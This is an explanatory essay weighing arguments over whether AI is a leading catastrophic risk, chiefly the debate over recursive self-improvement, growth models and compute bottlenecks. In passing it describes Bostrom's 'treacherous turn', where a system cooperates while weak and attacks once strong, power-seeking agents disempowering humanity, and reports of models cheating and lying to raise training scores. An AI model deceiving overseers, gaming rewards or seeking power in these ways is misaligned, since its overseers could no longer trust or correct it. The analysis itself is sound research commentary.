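# Arguments against treating AI as a leading catastrophic risk, and what that framing does to research, funding and policy

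## What does it mean to call AI a leading catastrophic risk?

Many lists of the gravest threats to humanity now include artificial intelligence (AI), alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Those who rank it there include some of the founders of modern machine learning and the heads of several of the largest AI companies. Other researchers reject the ranking. Some expect AI progress to stay gradual, some doubt that a very capable system would seek power or acquire much of it, and some think that work done today can do little about systems that don't exist yet.

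Framing an issue means presenting it in a way that makes some causes, harms and remedies more prominent than others. Presenting AI as a catastrophic risk draws attention to what very powerful systems may do in future, and makes safety research and limits on development seem the natural remedies. Presenting the same companies and products as a matter of corporate power draws attention to competition law, privacy and working conditions. Both descriptions may be accurate. The British magazine Prospect argued in September 2026 that the real counter-argument to predictions of extinction concerns the framing and not the probabilities. That may be right about public debate, but it does not settle whether the predictions are true. The framing could distort policy even if the predictions are sound, or lead to useful laws even if they are false, so its effects and the truth of the predictions need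 separate evidence.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as the deaths of many millions of people. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Extinction alone is not enough to define an existential catastrophe, because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only when the universe runs down. The catastrophe must therefore be dying out early.

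Catastrophic risk and existential risk overlap but are not the same. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, though humanity would very probably recover from it. If machines took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, humanity might still have lost its future.

### Possibility, ranking and priority

Someone who calls AI a leading catastrophic risk may be making any of three claims:

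- *Possibility*: AI could cause a catastrophe.
- *Ranking*: AI is among the likeliest causes of one.
- *Priority*: AI should therefore come first in research and policy.

A single plausible path is enough to show that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ranking AI among the leading risks requires some estimate for pandemics and nuclear war as well as for AI. Making it a priority also requires evidence that further work would lower the risk (its tractability) and that the same money and talent would not do more good elsewhere. A careful argument can support the first claim without supporting the other two. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines one specific worry about AI and sets aside which interventions are available and how they compare with work on other problems.

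One can argue that AI deserves priority because it could cause a catastrophe, without ranking it against other risks. Bostrom writes that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. In a world of eight billion people, work that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. On this reasoning, AI might deserve a great deal of attention even if it were an unlikely cause of disaster. But the argument holds only if there is reason to believe the work would reduce the risk at least slightly. It also applies equally well to asteroids and engineered viruses, so it cannot by itself put AI first.

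### From Good's machine to the warnings of 2026

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces worry about these risks to fiction by Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920), and then to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1960, Wiener warned about the difficulty of getting "the purpose put into the machine" to match what people want.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) introduced a step that later arguments depend on in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided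 that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of this passage tend to omit the proviso. For example, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it. Good still favored building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

Bostrom turned the idea into a sustained argument about danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the argument in steps. Intelligent systems can improve their own abilities, and this feedback makes superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task) a serious possibility within this century. A superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth. Its intelligence would not determine its goals,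 which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Whatever its goals were, gathering resources would help it reach them, which is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

On this view, good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence that a system is safe. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation benefits it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. If that is possible, even years of safe operation show less about a system's safety than they seem to. This also makes the argument hard to test, because a clean safety record is consistent with both its supporters' and its critics' views.

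The argument reached a mass audience in May 2023 through a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement places AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war rather than above them, and it gives no probability of extinction.

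Warnings became blunter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger," which is the strongest form of the ranking claim. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher should provoke such a strong reaction with claims that others had made for years. John Thornhill's *Going faster will only slow AI down* notes that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have accused the companies of neglecting safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Liron Shapira's *Trump and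 the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists beside a letter from employees of the laboratories. By November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had also written that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

People inside the AI laboratories have seen systems that outsiders have not, and their testimony about what those systems can do deserves attention. But they have no comparable experience of a superintelligence, so their claims about how one would behave, or whether society could contain it, are only about as credible as the arguments they give.

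### The standard argument in five premises

Proponents differ in detail, but most versions of the case for priority draw on the following premises:

1. *AI improves AI.* AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better systems, which then do more of it. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. *Capability rises far above human level.* Progress does not level off near the abilities of the best people but continues to superintelligence.
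3. *Capability brings power.* Systems that out-think people can also get control of money, machines, weapons or institutions.
4. *Systems pursue goals nobody intended.* Training leaves at least some of them with aims that conflict with human survival or human control.
5. *Work done now can change the outcome.* Research or policy undertaken today makes the bad result less likely.

The first four premises support the possibility claim and, if they are probable enough, the ranking claim. Priority needs the fifth as well.

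Paul Christiano (2026) gives a current version of the case in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano co-invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, and thinks billions of AI agents, better than the best humans at almost everything, could soon follow. They would have an advantage in hacking, persuasion, politics, robotics and new weapons. He argues that training rewards high scores, and that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalizing a model for this sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He recommends measures ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination and a deliberate slowdown.

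Not every version needs all five. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates Carlsmith's argument in six steps, each dated to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the right goals are much harder to make than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals seek power over people; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date. None of the six steps mentions AI improving AI, so showing that self-improvement will fizzle would rule out Good's explosion but would not refute Carlsmith's argument.

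Public debate is even more mixed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the statements of public figures into chains of reasoning. Four speakers rely on the idea of a hostile uprising like those in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, and four on the idea that humans could not understand alien minds. An objection to either idea may not address any of the five premises.

### Which premise the critics deny

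Few critics dispute every step of the argument. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the feedback loop in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Thorstad has elsewhere questioned the growth assumptions behind it. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea of intelligence far above the human level in an open letter, which Scott Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability from power. Thorstad is among the most detailed critics of the claims about AI's goals. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to a proposed treaty banning superintelligence, disputes both the diagnosis and the remedies.

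| Premise | Critic | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI improves AI | Salvaggio | That gains on tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, such as coding, amount to self-improvement |
| 2. Capability rises far above human level | Pinker, as quoted by Alexander | That intelligence is a single quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines |
| 3. Capability brings power | Narayanan | That a more capable system gains power over the world by that fact alone |
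| 4. Systems pursue goals nobody intended | Thorstad | That goals would go wrong badly enough for systems to seek humanity's permanent disempowerment |
| 5. Work done now can change the outcome | Persuasion | That the remedies on offer are realistic or effective |

These denials differ greatly in strength. Thorstad grants that some AI systems will have undesirable goals, but finds no good argument that the problem would be serious enough to cause a catastrophe. Pinker's objection looks more sweeping, but Alexander replies that the argument depends only on AI becoming more intelligent in the ordinary sense that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a reason why progress would stop just below the human level. This is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to stop there, but it gives less support to the claim that AI will keep improving at the same rate far beyond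 that level.

Some people who reject a premise still think AI can cause harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligent AI, but still objects to the attempt. A smaller group disputes the value judgement at the end of the argument, that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad mentions philosophers who would deny this, for example because they think bringing happy people into existence does not make the world better.

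### Doubting the direction, doubting the speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) offers another way to sort the critics. He attributes three beliefs to what he calls the superintelligence perspective: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each belief combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, and a person can accept the first view but reject the second.

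Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he finds none of their arguments conclusive. He thinks the strongest ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of society more gradual, not that AI is heading towards a different outcome. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that capabilities are advancing rapidly and do not assume that the human mind has anything a machine could not in principle reproduce.

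The distinction fits the dispute over self-improvement well, but it does not fit critics who doubt that anyone can build such powerful systems at all, because they do reject the direction. Thorstad associates this position with Landgrebe and Smith. The distinction also leaves out premise 4. Williams's three beliefs concern what AI can do and how the world changes, not what AI systems would aim at, and someone could expect superintelligence next year while also expecting it to follow instructions.

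A slower timetable also affects each of the claims about possibility, ranking and priority differently. If the transition takes forty years instead of four, a catastrophe remains possible, but AI ranks lower on any list of dangers for the coming decade. Its priority could fall because the problem is less urgent, or rise because engineers and governments have longer to find and repair what goes wrong, so their work may accomplish more.

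### Misuse by people

Besides the danger from systems that act against human wishes, people can also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five pathways by which AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, sorted by who, if anyone, intends the deaths. A state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself may intend them, or they may be unintended. Humans supply the intent in three of the five pathways. Critch and Tsimerman observe that survival requires blocking all five.

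A group could use AI to design a virus or disable a power grid without an intelligence explosion or a system that has goals of its own. The model would only have to be good enough to help. Salvaggio's doubts about self-improvement and Thorstad's about power-seeking don't rule out this kind of misuse, and several critics of the standard argument say so. Pinker rejects the doom scenarios but takes bioterrorism, cyberattack and unconstrained AI agents seriously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist", September 2026). Other objections apply to misuse as well. A critic who thinks that laboratory work is the hard part of making a bioweapon, or that AI helps defenders as much as attackers, has a reason to discount both routes.

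If AI could cause a catastrophe by several separate routes, refuting the argument for one route leaves the risk from the others. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who complain that readers mistake the case for AI risk for one long chain of premises, all of which must be true. As an invented example, suppose that each of the first four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a critic lowers the probability of one premise to 10 per cent and the others stay the same, the chance that all four are true falls to about 5 per cent. With an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe through misuse, the total risk is about 44 per cent before the criticism and about 10 per cent after it. Roughly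 half of the remaining risk comes from misuse, which the critic did not discuss.

Even here, AI's ranking is disputable. Persuasion grants that people could use AI to design deadly and highly contagious viruses, but points out that this danger exists without AI and that the same systems might produce vaccines quickly, or even a universal vaccine. If that is right, AI could cause a catastrophe and still lower the total risk to humanity.

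## Why do some researchers doubt that AI improving AI would cause a sudden jump?

Many of the gravest warnings about AI assume a sudden leap in what it can do, although a group could misuse AI without one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives several reasons to think rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and the public's ability to respond. Society would lose the chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. One AI with the wrong goals could corrupt all its successors, and a lead of a few months over a rival could decide the race.

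The jump these researchers doubt is usually Good's intelligence explosion, leading to a fast takeoff in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, months or at most a year or two. Most sceptics accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but they doubt that this feedback loop is strong enough, or would stay strong for long enough, to produce a jump.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

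In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that would then have to follow to produce what advocates of the hypothesis have in mind, which is machines far beyond human ability. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

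Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce a sudden jump. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most people who argue for a sudden jump therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last and the curve approaches a vertical line. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, but it reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, when the curve becomes vertical.

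Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is high, because such growth would be so unusual that the claim starts with a low probability. Showing that the growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, is not enough. Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a fair warning against extending a curve indefinitely. But the low starting probability applies to growth over several orders of magnitude. A system far less capable than the one in Chalmers's mouse comparison might still be dangerous, and a warning about it would carry a lighter burden of proof because it assumes less growth.

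Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are warier and swim deeper. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of hardware every two years between 1971 and 2014, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, and they made up the difference with far more labour and capital. Thorstad concedes that AI systems doing research would be better than people at mastering large bodies of knowledge, but he thinks they too would find new ideas harder to come by as the easier ones were used up.

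A third reason for doubt is that bottlenecks would limit how much the whole process could speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Bottlenecks would limit a jump but not rule one out. Research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, and if only a hundredth of the work couldn't be sped up, research could run up to a hundred times faster.

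The fourth reason is the physical limits on hardware. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter less to an explosion driven by better software on existing chips, which would depend on how much the software can still improve. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best achievable. Recent gains have been large, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

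Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that drive it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have been about 33 million times as intelligent in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad doubts that this claim makes sense.

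This last reason depends heavily on how progress is measured. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad invites those who expect a sudden jump to propose a better one, and mentions one from the computer scientist François Chollet, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Until the two sides agree on a measure, they may describe the same progress as either linear or exponential growth in intelligence.

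### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Thorstad then asks whether the best-known arguments for an explosion overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of AI would improve on the last by at least as much as the last improved on its predecessor. To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed only slightly, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

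Thorstad makes two objections to the comparison. First, it covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support.

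Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If an AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*², which leads to an explosion.

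Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to make more intelligent. Three are that engineers might quickly simplify and copy the first computer emulation of a human brain, that a system might absorb a huge body of text such as the Library of Congress, and that it might run on more or faster hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why any of them would take AI to superintelligence. The other two are that a single clever insight might unlock superintelligence and that AI might cross a threshold of general reasoning and apply that reasoning to itself. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hypothesis, since Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely.

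For the 1/*I* assumption, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thinks is broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double along with hardware, and that effort was not constant, since doubling hardware came to need eighteen times as much research as before. Whether this answers Bostrom depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the workforce grows, a comparison that neither formula makes easy to see.

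### The growth equation

In Thorstad's pond, the catch depends on how quickly the fish become scarce and also on how many people are fishing. If every catch paid for more anglers, it could keep growing in a pond that was getting harder to fish. Economists describe this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and that several researchers have since applied to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^l

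Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much can be done with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. R is research effort. The number b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The number l measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time, and it is below 1 when they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research, r, are l/b. When research effort and software both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort.

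While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1−b+l). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(l−b), which rises with A only if l is greater than b. Progress therefore accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

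With b = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few look like this:

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady pace |
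| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that, in the model, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, about 3.4 times the length of the first. Almost nobody takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the curve can become vertical only if the time needed for each round of improvement falls towards zero. In this example, researchers would have to devise, train and test improved systems in about 16 days for the tenth doubling and about 12 hours for the twentieth. A minimum of two weeks per round would end the acceleration, but by then software would already be about a thousand times more efficient, which is still a very large jump in less than three and a half years.

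The equation also shows that diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out acceleration, which is the main reply to Thorstad's second reason. His own example of chips illustrates this. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5 in an industry that economists cite as a prime case of falling research productivity. The effort needed for each doubling rose, but the effort needed for each additional transistor, which is closer to what Bostrom means by recalcitrance, fell enormously. Thorstad's point about rising effort therefore does not defeat Bostrom's argument without his further claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. He may well be right about that, since a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. For the same reason, the figure of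 5 cannot simply be applied to AI software.

Models of software efficiency partly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, because they require only more copies of an AI researcher, not cleverer ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the result as a labour explosion and something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that made it more intelligent. But the extra researchers would produce a jump in capability only if they had something useful to do.

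### What the estimates show

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined in 2024 whether returns to research are high enough for this kind of growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise their answer as that r may exceed 1, but the evidence is imperfect and varies by context. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work, along with 2025 research by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for the finding that past improvements in software did not make later ones easy enough for progress to accelerate under constant human effort, which means that b in the equation is greater than zero. The two findings are compatible. Ideas in AI do seem to get harder to find, but it is uncertain whether a growing AI workforce would more than make up for this.

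Cunningham and colleagues also attempt a direct test. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore too weak at present, but they think it is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, puts the shortfall much higher, at a factor of roughly five to ten. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

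All of these numbers are uncertain. AI companies hold the data that would settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But faster progress alone does not show that r exceeds 1, because AI can make research faster without making it accelerate on its own.

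### When thinking cannot replace experiments

AI researchers also run experiments, which need a great deal of computing power ("compute"), and the equation so far leaves this out. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, and testing each promising idea takes 1,000 of them for a day. The laboratory can test ten ideas a day, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. Better researchers might choose those ten more wisely, and the main question about the compute bottleneck is how much that would help.

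Whitfill and Wu describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can take the place of compute. They hold compute fixed and ask what would then make software progress explosive. Their conditions look like this in the notation used above:

| Can thinking replace compute? | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Partly (σ equal to 1) | A higher r: above 2, for example, if compute and thinking carry equal weight |
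| Hardly (σ below 1) | b below zero, so that each proportional improvement is easier to find than the last |

They consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could set off an explosion. The compute bottleneck argument therefore holds only if σ is below 1, while a software explosion requires σ to be at least 1 and r to be sufficiently high.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

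But experiments also became larger as the leading models grew. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford rather than how much computing it buys. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. The two results differ by far more than either one's standard error, so the answer depends on which version of the model is used.

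The data cannot settle which version is right. They include only 27 observations, the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio varied, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong.

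The second version also assumes that AI systems doing research would be no better than people at drawing conclusions about large models from small experiments. A system that could learn as much from a run a thousandth the size would ease the bottleneck without any new chips. There is some reason to expect this kind of improvement, since designing experiments carefully is a form of thinking. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so it eventually has to be tested at large scale, which is expensive.

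Human judgement is another bottleneck that works in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another, only some of which AI can do. Cheaper AI labour then makes the remaining human tasks the constraint, as in Thorstad's example of the last tenth. More capable AI instead shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. An explosion that starts with more copies of existing AI therefore depends on those copies learning to do the remaining work. The model leaves out shortages of compute, so Whitfill and Wu's question would remain open even if AI did all the thinking.

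Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop can change, and that progress may accelerate for a while before some scarce input becomes a bottleneck. If that acceleration were large enough, it could produce much of what people fear from an explosion, even if it did not last.

### Progress spread over many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, on the blog they shared. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small innovations by different people and firms, who copy from and trade with one another. A project that improved itself would still depend on what everyone else had discovered, so it could not easily race ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own way of thinking would differ from past inventions,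 which gave people better tools but did not change their brains.

Besiroglu similarly told Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw power increased dramatically, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, cities grew, and each of these changes depended on the others. On this view, very intelligent systems will be one part of a wider transformation. Besiroglu and Erdil both still expected explosive economic growth.

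The history of AI supports Hanson up to a point. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, but many researchers had already identified its central idea, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an argument that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. That is consistent with progress coming from many people's work. Patel draws the opposite lesson, that if breakthroughs come from combining existing ideas from neighbouring fields, a system that has read everything and never tires could find them much faster.

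Hanson's argument is more about who would lead than how fast AI as a whole would improve, since many companies could share in rapid progress. People who worry that a single system could take control have to assume it could improve faster than rivals could copy it. Hanson assumes that ideas will keep circulating and that innovators will keep depending on one another. That assumption looks weaker when a few companies own most of the best models and the computers that run them, though it would be somewhat stronger if their methods kept leaking or competitors made the same discoveries independently.

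### Friction, and Patel's replies

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors. He expects a year or more of rapid progress and "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But he thinks the trend will, in retrospect, look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

Lambert argues that self-improvement can run away only if models can keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. As a laboratory adds agents and compute, more of their work is wasted or repeated, which corresponds to a low l in the growth equation. He also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which further progress gets harder as scientists understand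 more about intelligence. That corresponds to a high b. Lambert is therefore predicting a low r, based more on experience of building models than on measurement.

Lambert's most specific worry is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen before, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers balance many measures at once and make several ideas work together. In post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

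Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers several objections of this kind, which he takes from readers rather than from Lambert. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. He agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that companies cannot simply hand all office work to it. But he argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because it offers many clear measures of success, and that progress in this narrow field then improves AI in general. He imagines as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

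One reader objected that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure, since a system can raise a badly chosen score without becoming more capable. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as the prediction error that Lambert mentions. Others would test general ability more directly, for example how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for narrow purposes often turn out to be general, such as the transformer, which researchers built for translation and later used to generate text and images.

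These replies weaken the charge of narrowness but do not remove it. A test of unfamiliar games would be much harder to pass with a trick than a measure based on a single error rate. But Lambert is also concerned about the judgement needed to improve many things together, which a longer list of measures does not supply. Patel's argument depends on gains in the measurable parts of research carrying over to the rest, while Lambert's depends on the rest staying both important and hard to automate.

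A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate and check its own training examples in mathematics and coding, but suggests that it will probably need new methods to learn as much from each example as people do. Patel responds with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The main improvements came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which are the work of machine-learning researchers rather than experts in other subjects. If AI can do that work, a shortage of data becomes another research problem it can work on. However, the datasets were public and the finding applies only to the first stage,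 so it provides little evidence on whether later training needs new material from doctors, lawyers or engineers.

Patel's main analogy is with mathematics. He points out that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems. He grants that AI has progressed more on questions with checkable answers than on inventing new theories. But AI companies, unlike mathematicians, care mainly about whether a method works, so he expects systems that can work through well-defined problems to be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

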